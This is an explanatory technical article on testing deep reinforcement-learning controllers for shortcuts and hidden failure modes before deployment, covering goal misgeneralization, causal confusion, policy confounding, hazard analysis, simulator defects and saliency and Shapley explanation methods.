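# Finding shortcuts and hidden failure modes in deep reinforcement-learning controllers before deployment

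## What shortcuts and hidden failure modes are, and why good scores conceal them

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to control something by trial and error. The network chooses actions, a simulator or a machine responds, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which earned a high score become more likely. The method works well on video games and simulated robots, and engineers would like to use it for vehicles, industrial machinery and other equipment that can hurt people when it fails. Someone has to examine such a controller before it goes into service, and its score is not enough to judge it by, because a controller can earn an excellent score for a bad reason.

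A simple example is a controller that heats one room. Every minute it receives an *observation* consisting of the room temperature, the outdoor temperature and the time of day. The *policy* is the trained function that maps this observation to an action, here turning the heater on or off. Each action is followed by a *reward*, for example 0 if the room is between 19 and 22 degrees and −1 otherwise. A *rollout* is one run of the policy from a starting state to the end of the episode, here one simulated day, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. Training increases the average return. A routine test then runs the policy for several hundred simulated days and again reports the average return.

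Suppose the training simulator replays much the same weather every day, so the room always gets cold at about six in the evening. A policy will do well whether it switches the heater on when the room is cold or when the clock reaches six.

"Heat at six" is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that works in training because a cue accompanies the right action, but fails when the cue no longer matches that action, as will happen on the first cold afternoon. The broader term *hidden failure mode* covers any repeatable failure of the policy that its routine tests do not reveal. A shortcut usually creates one, but a policy can also have one without relying on any cue that an examiner could name.

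### What it means for a policy to depend on a feature

An engineer who suspects that the controller relies on the clock can test this with an *intervention*, setting the clock reading to a chosen value while holding the rest of the observation fixed. Logs showing that the heater is on at six and off at noon are weak evidence, because the room is also colder at six.

Write the observation as (z, x), where z is the suspect feature and x is everything else. The policy's *action* depends causally on z if, for some x,

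π(a | z, x) ≠ π(a | z′, x),

that is, if the probabilities of the actions a change when z becomes z′ and x stays as it was. The policy's *return* depends causally on z if

E[return | do(z throughout)] ≠ E[return | do(z′ throughout)].

Here E is the average over rollouts, and "do" is the standard notation for a value that an experimenter sets rather than observes. In the example, the experimenter runs whole days with the clock reading frozen at noon, then whole days with it frozen at six, and compares the discomfort.

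The answers can differ. Freezing the clock reading may make the policy switch the heater on when the room would have stayed comfortable anyway, in which case the action depends on the clock but the return hardly does. If the experimenter alters only the reading that the policy receives, the return cannot change unless an action does. Altering the world can change the return without changing any action, as when opening a window lowers the return of a policy that has no window sensor.

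An *off-distribution input* is one unlike those in training, and the network's output on it may be arbitrary. If the room was never cold at noon in training, then a noon clock with a cold room is such an input. A changed action there could mean that the policy uses the clock, or only that the combination was absent from training. It is therefore easier to suspect the clock than to show that the policy depends on it, which takes a careful experiment.

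### Cues in the training environment: CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contains the standard demonstration. It uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent (the usual word for a policy acting in its environment) starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The team trained the agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the team moved it to a random place that the agent could reach.

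The agents still moved through the levels skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the policy keeps its abilities in the new conditions but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward.

Training on a hundred thousand levels did not prevent this, because the layouts varied but the coin was always in the same place. When the team placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer, and more randomization reduced it further.

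The policies' behaviour fits two rules, "go right" and "go to the wall". To separate them, the team made the end wall permeable. The agent walked on through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, which favours "go right". The coin may still have had some influence, because the trained agents missed it less often than the team calculated an agent would if the coin were invisible. This was true even when the coin had never moved during training.

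Other parts of the system may not reveal a policy's aims. PPO also trains a critic, which estimates the return still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was highest near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, while the policy continued past it. The critic and the policy therefore relied on different cues, neither of which was the coin.

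The route to a shortcut is the same in CoinRun and in the heated room:

1. A cue accompanies the right action throughout training.
2. The intended rule and the cue-following rule therefore earn the same return, or nearly the same.
3. The training algorithm works from rewards alone, so nothing in the score favours the intended rule.
4. The choice falls to whatever the network picks up more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect this to be a rule that uses simpler features, or one that pays off more often along the way.
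5. In use, the cue and the right action separate, and the policy goes on following the cue.

In a companion experiment, the team trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. Widening the region helped, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, so the 2% should not be treated as a general recommendation. The researchers deliberately built these correlations into games, so the experiments show that a skilful policy can follow the wrong cue, but not how often this happens in controllers for real equipment. Less deliberate cases include Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle and robot policies whose training data lacked variety.

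### Cues that are effects of the action: causal confusion

Some controllers learn from recorded demonstrations instead of reward. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a failure particular to this kind of learning. A car's camera films both the road and the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The lamp predicts braking very well in the recordings, so a network can fit the data by braking when the lamp is on. This fails on the road because the lamp lights up only after the car brakes, and a network that waits for the lamp never starts braking.

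The lamp is an effect of braking, but the network uses it as if it were a cause. Switching the lamp on or off by hand would expose the mistake, because the expert's braking would not change. The recordings contain no such intervention, and in them the lamp always matches the brake pedal.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect from the car thought experiment in MountainCar (a car that must rock its way up a hill), Hopper (a one-legged simulated robot) and three Atari games. They trained networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, but gave some of them the previous action as an extra input. All the networks reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the networks without the extra input approached the expert's reward, while those with it needed many more to get there or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input had a lower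 prediction error but also a lower game score, so an engineer who selected by prediction error would have picked the worse controller.

De Haan and colleagues also cite driving results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the game Grand Theft Auto V. Networks that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than networks that didn't (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but they drove about half as far and had more collisions (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55). De Haan and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings, but it looks weaker because the collision figures have wide spreads and the comparison is between two separately trained networks, with no intervention on the path information in either.

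*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) later gave the name "copycat problem" to the case in which the misleading cue is the previous action. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe the general symptom as low error in open loop, where the network predicts actions on recorded data, but poor performance in closed loop, where its own actions determine what it observes next. Prediction error on recordings is therefore no substitute for rollouts, though rollouts can also miss failures.

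### Cues that the policy creates: policy confounding

In CoinRun the designers introduced the misleading correlation, and in the car example it was already in the recordings. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that a reinforcement-learning policy can also create such a correlation itself by behaving in a regular way. They call this *policy confounding*.

Their worked example is a small maze with a start cell at the left and two goals at the right, one green and one purple. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start cell. Reaching the goal of the signalled colour gives a reward of +1, reaching the other gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent observes its location at every step and can remember earlier observations.

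An agent that wanders at random has to remember the signal, since it may reach the far end by any route. But a trained agent immediately goes up if the signal is green or down if it is purple, then takes the shortest path. From the first step onward, its location shows which signal it saw, so the network can drop the signal from its calculation without performing any worse.

Compare a policy that remembers the signal with one that reads only its location:

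| Signal | Path the agent is on | Policy that remembers the signal | Policy that reads location only | Do usual rollouts get here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | Green goal, +1 | Green goal, +1 | Yes |
| Purple | Purple | Purple goal, +1 | Purple goal, +1 | Yes |
| Green | Purple | Green goal, +1 | Purple goal, −1 | Never |
| Purple | Green | Purple goal, +1 | Green goal, −1 | Never |

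The policies differ only in the last two rows, which describe situations that neither policy ever brings about. Two policies that start from the same states and take the same actions in every state they visit generate the same rollouts with the same probabilities, so their average returns are identical. Running more rollouts would not help tell them apart, because none would include the situations where the policies differ.

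Suau and colleagues express this with do-notation. Under the trained policy, the agent always gets a reward of +1 for reaching the green goal. Under do(location = green goal), where an experimenter puts the agent there regardless of how the episode began, the reward may be +1 or −1, because the signal could have been either colour. Confounding is this difference between what holds when the agent follows its policy and what holds under intervention.

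To see whether this happens in real training, they trained agents with PPO in the ordinary maze and tested them at intervals in a copy with a patch of ice, which slides the agent from one path to the other. The ice only takes the agent to places it could have reached in the original maze. At first the return rose in both mazes. Then, as the policy settled on its preferred paths, further training lowered the return in the icy maze, while the return in the ordinary maze showed no sign of a problem.

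They also tested the mechanism by switching the remembered signal from green to purple, leaving the rest of the memory unchanged, and measuring how far the action probabilities moved. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a marked effect at the top right of the maze, where the agent has to choose. By 100,000 steps, the policy had stopped using the signal there, and the switch affected its action probabilities only at the start cell.

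Training on more varied experience can help, but not always. DQN trains on a store of experience from earlier versions of the policy. It did well in both mazes when the store held 100,000 experiences, but deteriorated on the ice when it held only the latest 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline. In another grid world from the same paper, where the agent must collect a key before it opens a door, random actions were not enough.

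These worlds are tiny, and Suau and colleagues leave open how much policy confounding matters in realistic ones, but the argument about visited states does not depend on size. Disturbances push physical equipment off its usual path, which ought to dilute the correlations, but a good controller suppresses those disturbances. It seems likely that the better a controller holds its plant in a narrow band, the less we can learn from its routine rollouts about how it behaves outside that band.

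Results on larger simulated bodies are similar. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, started each test agent from the middle of a successful run by another, independently trained agent. On Humanoid, a two-legged simulated robot, PPO agents failed in 3.9% of regular tests and from 81.6% of the states that other PPO agents had reached. For soft actor-critic (SAC), another training algorithm, the figures were 0.92% and 38.0%. Success was possible from these states, since the agents that had reached them kept running. On Ant, a four-legged body that is harder to tip over, the failure rates were only about 2 to 10%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the body.

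Suau and colleagues interpret these falls as a simple form of policy confounding, and they may be right. But Lan and colleagues neither identify a cue nor intervene on one, so they have shown a hidden failure mode without establishing its cause.

### Wrong rewards, missing skill and faulty sensors

Other faults can look like a shortcut but need different repairs. One is a wrong reward, where the designers' formula rewards something they did not intend and the policy does it. Computing the training reward on the failed rollout helps distinguish the two. The total is high if the reward is wrong and low if the policy learned a shortcut, as with the CoinRun agent that reached the wall without the coin and earned nothing.

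An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct and the training data contain everything needed to work out the intended rule. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields gave protection but no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step test episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. Any controller that runs for much longer in service than in its training episodes may fail the same way.

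Lacking a skill is different from pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert partner who showed the way. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they replaced the expert with a partner who took a wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though the penalties were part of its observation. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization, because the agent remained competent. They also require that the policy be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would produce it. The distinction is not always sharp. A humanoid that falls over from an unfamiliar posture lacks a skill, but this may be because its training rewarded a narrow habit.

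A sensor fault gives the policy incorrect input. If the thermometer reads 21 degrees in a room that is at 15, a policy that responds correctly to the reading will leave the heater off. We can test for this by giving the policy the true temperature at the same moment. The failure will disappear if the sensor caused it, but remain if the policy was relying on the clock. Some failures involve both a sensor fault and a flaw in the policy. The upside-down view was in effect a camera fault, but it also exposed a skill that the policy lacked.

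### Equal scores, different policies

When several rules earn the same return, luck may determine which one a given training run produces. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline *underspecified* when it can return many predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the training conditions. If the pipeline selects predictors only by that score, which of them it returns is arbitrary.

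In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on identical data with identical code. They varied only the random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and other chance elements of training. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so most engineers would consider them identical. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, some twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test did little to predict how well it would handle the pixelated images. The spread also varied with the type of distortion, and changes in brightness produced a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

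D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with *structural* failure, in which the training conditions reward using the cue. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. The best-scoring predictor there has to use the ink, so one would expect every retrained copy to show the same defect. However, finding the same defect in every copy does not reliably show that the data is at fault. In CoinRun, a policy that went to the coin would have earned full marks in training, so the task was underspecified, as Langosco and colleagues observe. Yet their agents failed in the same way across seeds. A network's preference for the easier rule can be strong enough to produce the same failure in every training run.

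D'Amour and colleagues tested classifiers and other predictors, but no reinforcement-learning policies. The closest evidence for control comes from Lan and colleagues. Their ten SAC agents on Humanoid were trained with the same algorithm in the same environment, and all had nearly perfect records in ordinary tests. When the agents took over from one another, however, the failure rate was 38.0% with a spread of ±33.9 points, because some pairings went well and others very badly. Test results therefore apply only to the particular weights tested. A retrained controller is a new policy and has to be tested again, even if its code and score are the same.

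## Preparing the tests: suspects, hazards and a simulator that can be altered

A controller needs new tests each time it is retrained, but most of the preparation does not depend on the network's weights, so examiners can do it once and reuse it for every version. They should finish it before they see how the policy performs, because afterwards they could easily dismiss an unwelcome result as unimportant.

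### Listing what the policy observes

The preparation begins with an inventory of every feature in the observation, with the task's reason for using it, if there is one. For the heated room it might look like this:

| Feature | What the task needs it for | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Room temperature | Deciding whether to heat | The policy ignores it |
| Outdoor temperature | Heating early when the room will soon lose heat | The policy uses it in place of the room temperature |
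| Time of day | Nothing, if the comfort range is the same all day | The policy heats by the clock |

For a policy that receives camera images, the entries should be things in the picture, such as a coin, a wall or the background colour, rather than pixels.

Suau and colleagues define exactly which features a task needs. A set of features is sufficient if it predicts the reward and its own next values as well as the full state does, whatever the agent does. It is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature that belongs to no minimal set is *superfluous*. In their maze with two coloured goals, the agent needs only the start signal and its current location, so everything else is superfluous, including its earlier moves. Nobody is likely to compute minimal sets for a real machine, but the definition implies that the task does not need a feature that helps only while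 the policy follows its usual path.

The inventory has to cover necessary features as well as unnecessary ones. The trained maze agent was right to use its location but failed because it ignored the signal, and a list of forbidden features would not have revealed this. Timers, body posture and previous actions are suspect in almost any controller, since Suau and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents used each of them to tell how far an episode had progressed.

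An engineer can use the inventory immediately by withholding superfluous features from the controller. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of PPO whose policy and critic receive only the "core" features, so they cannot exploit the others. This requires knowing which features are core and being able to remove the rest. A clock reading is easy to remove, but a dashboard lamp in a camera image is harder. Such a filter would not have helped the maze agent.

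### Finding features that move together

Next, the examiner measures which features vary together in logged rollouts. For numerical features, the usual measure is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when two features have no linear relation. Mutual information also detects nonlinear relations and works for categories such as colour. The examiner computes one of these measures for every pair of features and for each feature against the action. Including short delays helps detect relations such as a brake lamp lighting up just after the pedal moves.

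Each strongly correlated pair is a possible shortcut, because the network could use either feature in place of the other. The most suspicious pairs are those in which only one feature should matter for the task, as with the room temperature and the clock. A high correlation in the logs shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the policy used it.

Whether two features are correlated can depend on which policy produced the rollouts. The maze agent's location, for example, reveals the start signal only under the trained policy, so it is worth logging an early or deliberately erratic policy alongside the final one. If the features are correlated under both, the environment probably links them. If they are correlated only under the final policy, that policy's regular behaviour is the likely cause, and the other logs already contain situations that separate them.

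Screening cannot detect anything about a condition that never varied. If every training run was on dry asphalt, the logs contain no correlation between the road surface and anything else. The inventory should list such constants too, and hazard analysis can help decide which to vary.

### From hazards to test conditions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, starts from the harm and works back to the controller. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, then the *hazards*, which are system states that could lead to a loss, and then the *unsafe control actions* that could cause each hazard. A control action can be unsafe because the controller fails to take it when needed, takes it when it should not, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The analyst then asks which conditions would cause each unsafe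 action.

Ordinary STPA works from a diagram of the control system's parts, but a neural network has no such diagram. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the mission into phases and tests the trained policy in each. Its example is a simulated delivery drone, trained with PPO, that must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. One unsafe control action is steering away from an obstacle too weakly, which wind might cause. The drone got past a tree in every run without wind, in 95% of runs with wind at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s.

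Even in the windless runs, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the limit allowed. The success rate in those runs was perfect, and only the distance measurement, which came from the hazard analysis, revealed the problem. Senczyszyn and colleagues still conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own separation limit. They also plot only 20 runs per condition, so a 95% success rate means a single failure.

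*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) gives a fuller example. The manoeuvre is a J-turn, in which a car accelerates in reverse, swings round by 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The controller is a schedule of five phases, with conditions for switching between them. Language-model agents tuned it after each simulated trial. Because it is not a deep reinforcement-learning network, its failure rates are weak evidence about deep policies, but the method of preparing the tests can be used for them too.

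For each physical limit, the team asked how the manoeuvre could violate it, which measurement would reveal the violation, which control decision would cause it, and which condition would make that decision more likely. This gave four chains:

| Failure mode | Measurable sign | Unsafe control action | What to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car turns too little or too far | Heading change during the manoeuvre | Switching phase too early or too late | Switching thresholds, initial state |
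| The tyres run out of grip | Peak lateral acceleration | Steering harder than friction allows | Weather and road friction |
| The spin gets out of control | Peak rate of rotation | Letting the rotation grow too far | Reverse speed, steering |
| The car rolls too far | Peak roll angle | Shifting too much load to one side | Reverse speed, road friction |

The entry for grip follows from the friction circle,

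√(F_x² + F_y²) ≤ μF_z,

where F_x and F_y are a tyre's forces along and across its direction of travel, F_z is the load on it and μ is the friction coefficient. Rain lowers μ, which leaves less force for turning. Training never varied μ, so a good training score reveals nothing about how the controller copes with rain. Chandra Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete. It omits actuator faults, sensing errors and other road users.

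### Acceptance limits and reserved conditions

An acceptance limit turns each measurable sign into a pass or a fail. The J-turn controller's training objective penalized the final heading error, collisions and jerk, so it could not distinguish a car that had settled from one that was still sliding. The acceptance test required the car to turn 180 degrees, give or take 10, while the controller was active. To check that the car had settled, the test also required it to rotate no faster than 20 degrees per second over the last half-second and to keep its heading within 15 degrees of its direction of travel during that time.

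The simulation software had its own, looser score, which counted any heading within 25 degrees of 180 as a success and kept measuring after the controller had handed back control. The two criteria disagreed on 191 of 1,152 trials. The setting with the highest looser score, 54.2%, had no trials that passed the acceptance test. In that setting, the car typically stopped turning at 158 degrees and coasted the rest of the way after the hand-off. Since the choice between two plausible criteria can reverse the ranking of settings, the examiner should write down the criterion before anyone sees which settings do best under it.

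Engineers should also reserve some conditions for the final test. Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages at each wind level after seeing their wind results. This was a sensible repair, but those wind levels can no longer serve as an independent test of the repaired policy. The reserved set should contain new kinds of condition, such as a cluster of trees in a gusty crosswind, not just new random seeds for conditions the engineers have already used.

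### Where the stunt controller failed

Chandra Shekar and colleagues varied six settings in the driving simulator CARLA: four kinds of weather, two times of day, four waiting times before the manoeuvre, four reverse speeds, three headings at which to switch phase, and three lengths of driving after the hand-off. They ran each of the 1,152 combinations once.

The time of day and the driving after the hand-off were controls. Neither should affect this manoeuvre, so a difference would have pointed to a fault in the test setup. The controller passed 16.8% of the daytime trials and 17.0% of the night-time ones, and the three lengths of driving gave rates from 16.7% to 17.2%. (For a policy that steers by camera, lighting would be a suspect and could not serve as a control.)

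Overall, 215 trials completed the turn and 195 of those also ended in a settled state, an acceptance rate of 16.9%. The *failure region*, meaning the set of conditions that the test rejects, had a clear structure:

- With a reverse-speed threshold of 10 m/s, acceptance was between 37.5% and 56.2%, depending on the heading threshold.
- At 6 m/s, the car succeeded only with the earliest switch, at 75 degrees, where acceptance was 43.8%.
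- At 14 m/s and above, it almost never succeeded.
- When the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car in the scene, all trials failed in every kind of weather.

Switching later helped at 10 m/s but ruined the turn at 6 m/s, so testing the thresholds one at a time would have been misleading.

The developers had reported 90.11% success in the original conditions, and Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute nearly all of the fall to the new test conditions. This overstates what they found about the trained controller, because the switching thresholds are part of the controller's own schedule and changing them tests a detuned controller. The 16.9% average also weights every combination of conditions equally rather than by how often drivers meet it, so it is not a failure rate in service and is less useful than the map of where the controller fails.

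The team also checked whether a search with fewer trials could find the same map. This search started at the extremes of each range and then refined the boundary between acceptance and rejection. In 631 trials it found 181 of the 195 accepted combinations, but it missed two settings where success was rare. In a good controller failures are rare, so a search that starts from the extremes could miss them in the same way.

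### What the simulator must allow

The examiner must be able to set the simulation's underlying state, not only the starting conditions its designers offer. Testing the maze agent, for example, requires putting it on the wrong path with the right signal in its memory. If the policy has a memory, the examiner must also be able to save and restore it.

The simulator should also let testers change correlated features separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes HackAtari, which does this for Atari games by overwriting values in the game's memory. It offers more than 224 variations across more than 33 games. The variations run about as fast as the original games, and most of them alter or remove one part of the game. A simulator for industrial equipment needs similar access to its variables, for example to change the weather without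 changing the time of day.

Finally, the simulator should be able to replay a run exactly from its random seed. Otherwise, a difference between an original run and an altered one may be due to chance. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each of 220 CARLA scenarios ten times without changing anything (*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*). In 96 of them (43.6%), the number of safety violations varied between runs. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, this happened in 3 of 1,000 scenarios, though with a different driving policy. Nearly all the CARLA runs diverged within the first three observations, so the variation arises mainly when the simulator sets up the scene.

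Some of the randomness may come from the controller. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes an elevator system whose simulator is deterministic but whose dispatcher uses a randomized search. The examiner should therefore fix the random seeds in both the simulator and the controller, repeat the unaltered run several times, and trust only differences that exceed the spread among the repeats. The J-turn study ran each combination only once, but its controls should have no effect, so it effectively ran each combination of the other factors six times. Comparing the outcomes within each group of six would show how far chance affected individual results. The flat averages for the controls do not show this, because individual passes and failures can cancel out.

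### Defects that imitate or conceal failures

Several apparent failures in the J-turn study may have come from the simulation. In total, 73 acceptable trials failed the software's own score only because the software had registered collisions while resetting the scene. Acceptance was only 4.9% in fog, against 22.6% in rain, but the cars in the fog trials were already rolling at 0.49 m/s when the manoeuvre began, so the low rate could be due to the fog, the rolling or both. The failures after a half-second wait probably arose because the simulator had just placed the car and it was still settling on its suspension, which would not happen to a car that had been standing in a real street.

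Other defects make a controller look safer than it is. When the team performed two J-turns with a real car, the car turned by 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, close to the simulated average of 181.6. But it rolled by about 2 to 2.6 degrees, roughly ten times as much as in the simulator, even though its lateral acceleration was much lower. The real car's lower speed explains some of the difference in acceleration, but the simulated car cornered harder and should have rolled more. Its suspension was apparently too stiff. A controller could very easily stay within a roll limit in that simulator, so the simulator's results cannot rule out the fourth failure mode in the table.

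Simplified simulators can hide many failures. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared detailed driving simulators with simpler ones that supply perfect object positions in place of sensor data. In a scenario where another car cuts in, searches in the simple simulator averaged 612 tests each and found no failures that the detailed one confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator found about 129 failures in 320 tests.

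A common precaution is to run a test in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests that results should be more reliable when both agree. However, in the comparison by Sorokin and colleagues, the paired simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but mostly on passes. They agreed on a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. Sorokin and colleagues write that the simple simulators missed failures more often than they reported false ones, but the published precision and recall imply the opposite. Either way, discarding every failure that only one simulator reports would remove most of the reported failures, so it is better to investigate the disagreements.

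### Working from logs or hardware

Without a simulator, an examiner can still complete the inventory, screen the logs for correlations and look for rare moments when a cue that usually predicts the right action did not. If the network is available, the examiner can also edit a recorded observation and see whether the action changes. The examiner cannot tell from the logs how the return would change, because the logs contain only the results of the actions the policy took.

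Engineers can use hardware to test suspicions that come from logs directly. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In its training demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with a particular background colour. When tested against white, the usual background for horizontal pulls, the robot succeeded in only 44% of trials, often pulling horizontally and bringing down the book on top. The researchers traced these failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white. They rebalanced the data and retrained the policy, and success rose to 84%. This policy learned by imitation, and the improvement came from retraining, so the result supports the suspicion about colour but doesn't isolate its effect. Repeating the same arrangement of books against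 the other background would test it more directly.

Trials on dangerous equipment have to be few and cautious. Chandra Shekar and colleagues drove their real J-turns at about 6 m/s, where the simulation predicted a safe turn. Two successes at that speed are almost no evidence about the failure region, but they were enough to expose the error in the simulated suspension.

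## Using explanation methods to find suspicious features

An *explanation-based audit* starts from the available shortcuts identified in the inventory and logs, and looks for signs of which ones the policy used. Most explanation methods produce an *attribution*, a number or heat map that assigns each input a share of the policy's output. Others produce a readable copy of the policy, an altered example or a selection of important moments. Any of these can raise a suspicion, but none proves that the policy depends on a feature, so the audit should end in a hypothesis that an experiment could refute.

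### Saliency maps

For a policy that receives images, the usual attribution is a *saliency map*, which marks the parts of the image that seem to matter most for the action. *Gradient saliency* computes the derivative of an action's probability with respect to every pixel or sensor reading. A large derivative means a tiny change in that input would noticeably change the probability. One backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives, so this method needs the least computation, but it requires access to the weights. It can also miss a feature that matters only when it changes a lot. If the heating policy is already 99.9% certain to switch the heater on at six, moving the clock by a minute may make no difference, although moving it to noon would.

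A map of a single moment reveals little about the policy as a whole. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combines the gradients from many moments. For each of n states in the rollouts, the method computes gᵢ, the direction of change in the observation that moves the policy away from its preferred action fastest. It then finds the direction z, of length 1, that maximizes

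(1/n) Σᵢ ⟨z, gᵢ⟩²,

where ⟨z, gᵢ⟩² is large when z lies along the same line as gᵢ. Since z has the same dimensions as an observation, an auditor can display it as a picture.

Korkmaz also checked how much these results depend on the choice of rollouts by comparing two sets from the same policy in the same unaltered Atari game. In Freeway, the direction computed from one set captured 99% as much of the other set's sensitivity as the best possible direction did. In Pong, it captured only 49% as much. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation on fresh rollouts before drawing strong conclusions from a map.

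*Perturbation saliency* alters part of the observation and measures how far the policy's output moves. The score of feature i is proportional to

E[‖π(s) − π(s′)‖²],

where s is the original observation, s′ is a copy with feature i altered, π(s) is the list of action probabilities, and E is the average over the altered copies. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, describe several versions. Greydanus and colleagues blur small patches at regular intervals. Puri and colleagues, in a method called SARFA, discount effects on actions other than the one they want to explain. Iyer and colleagues paint whole objects grey, which gives *object saliency*.

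Object saliency suits an audit best, because its output is a list of things, such as coins and walls, that the auditor can compare directly with the inventory. It requires software that finds the objects reliably. The auditor must also run the network once for each patch or object, but does not need the weights. An 80 × 80 image with a patch at every fifth pixel needs 16 × 16 = 256 runs.

In CoinRun, a saliency map that repeatedly highlighted the end wall but not the coin would suggest that the policy ignored the coin. But a method that alters one feature at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. For example, suppose a policy turns on the heater when the room is cold or the clock shows six. If both are true, changing either one alone leaves the heater on, so both features score zero.

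Zuo and colleagues avoid this by training a second network, VisionMask, to mark the set of pixels behind each action. They gave the policy only the marked pixels and counted how often it chose the same action as before. In Super Mario Bros. it did so 95.9% of the time with VisionMask and 16.9% with SARFA. In a highway driving simulator the figures were 98.1% and 97.6%. This test favours VisionMask because its training rewards it for preserving the action in this way. Zuo and colleagues also deleted pixels from most to least important and measured how quickly the action's probability fell. On that test, VisionMask beat SARFA by 2.5 points or less in every environment except Super Mario Bros.

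### Shapley values

Shapley values deal with substitutes by considering every combination of features. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Here the players are the features. Let F be the set of all n features, and let v(C) be the quantity to explain when only the features in the subset C are known. The share of feature i is

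φᵢ = Σ_{C ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ].

The share φᵢ is the average change in v when feature i is revealed, taken over all orders in which the features can be revealed one at a time. The shares add up to the difference between v with all features revealed and v with none revealed.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three uses, each with its own v:

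| Use | What v(C) measures |
|---|---|
| Explaining behaviour | The probability of an action when the policy knows only the features in C |
| Explaining outcomes | The return when the policy knows only the features in C in this state, but sees everything in all other states |
| Explaining predictions | An estimate of the return, such as the critic's, from the features in C |

Their example is a car that follows road signs. It turns right at the first junction, where the sign shows a right arrow and 10 miles, and left at the second, where the sign shows a left arrow and 2 miles. With no information from the sign, the probability of turning right is 0.5, the average over the two junctions. Knowing the arrow, the distance or both raises the probability at the first junction to 1. The arrow's share of this increase is the average of what it adds before and after the distance is known, ½[(1 −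 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25. The distance has the same share.

Both routes from the first junction are equally long, so each feature's share of the outcome there is zero. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The return is 9 if the car has access to either feature and averages 4 if it has neither and must guess, so each feature's share is half the difference, 2.5.

This resembles the earlier distinction between whether a policy's action depends on a feature and whether its return does, but the outcome version hides information in only one state. Hiding the clock for a single minute would barely affect a day's comfort, even if the heating policy could not manage without the clock. Explanations of the critic's predictions are weaker evidence about the policy, because the critic may rely on different cues, as it did in CoinRun.

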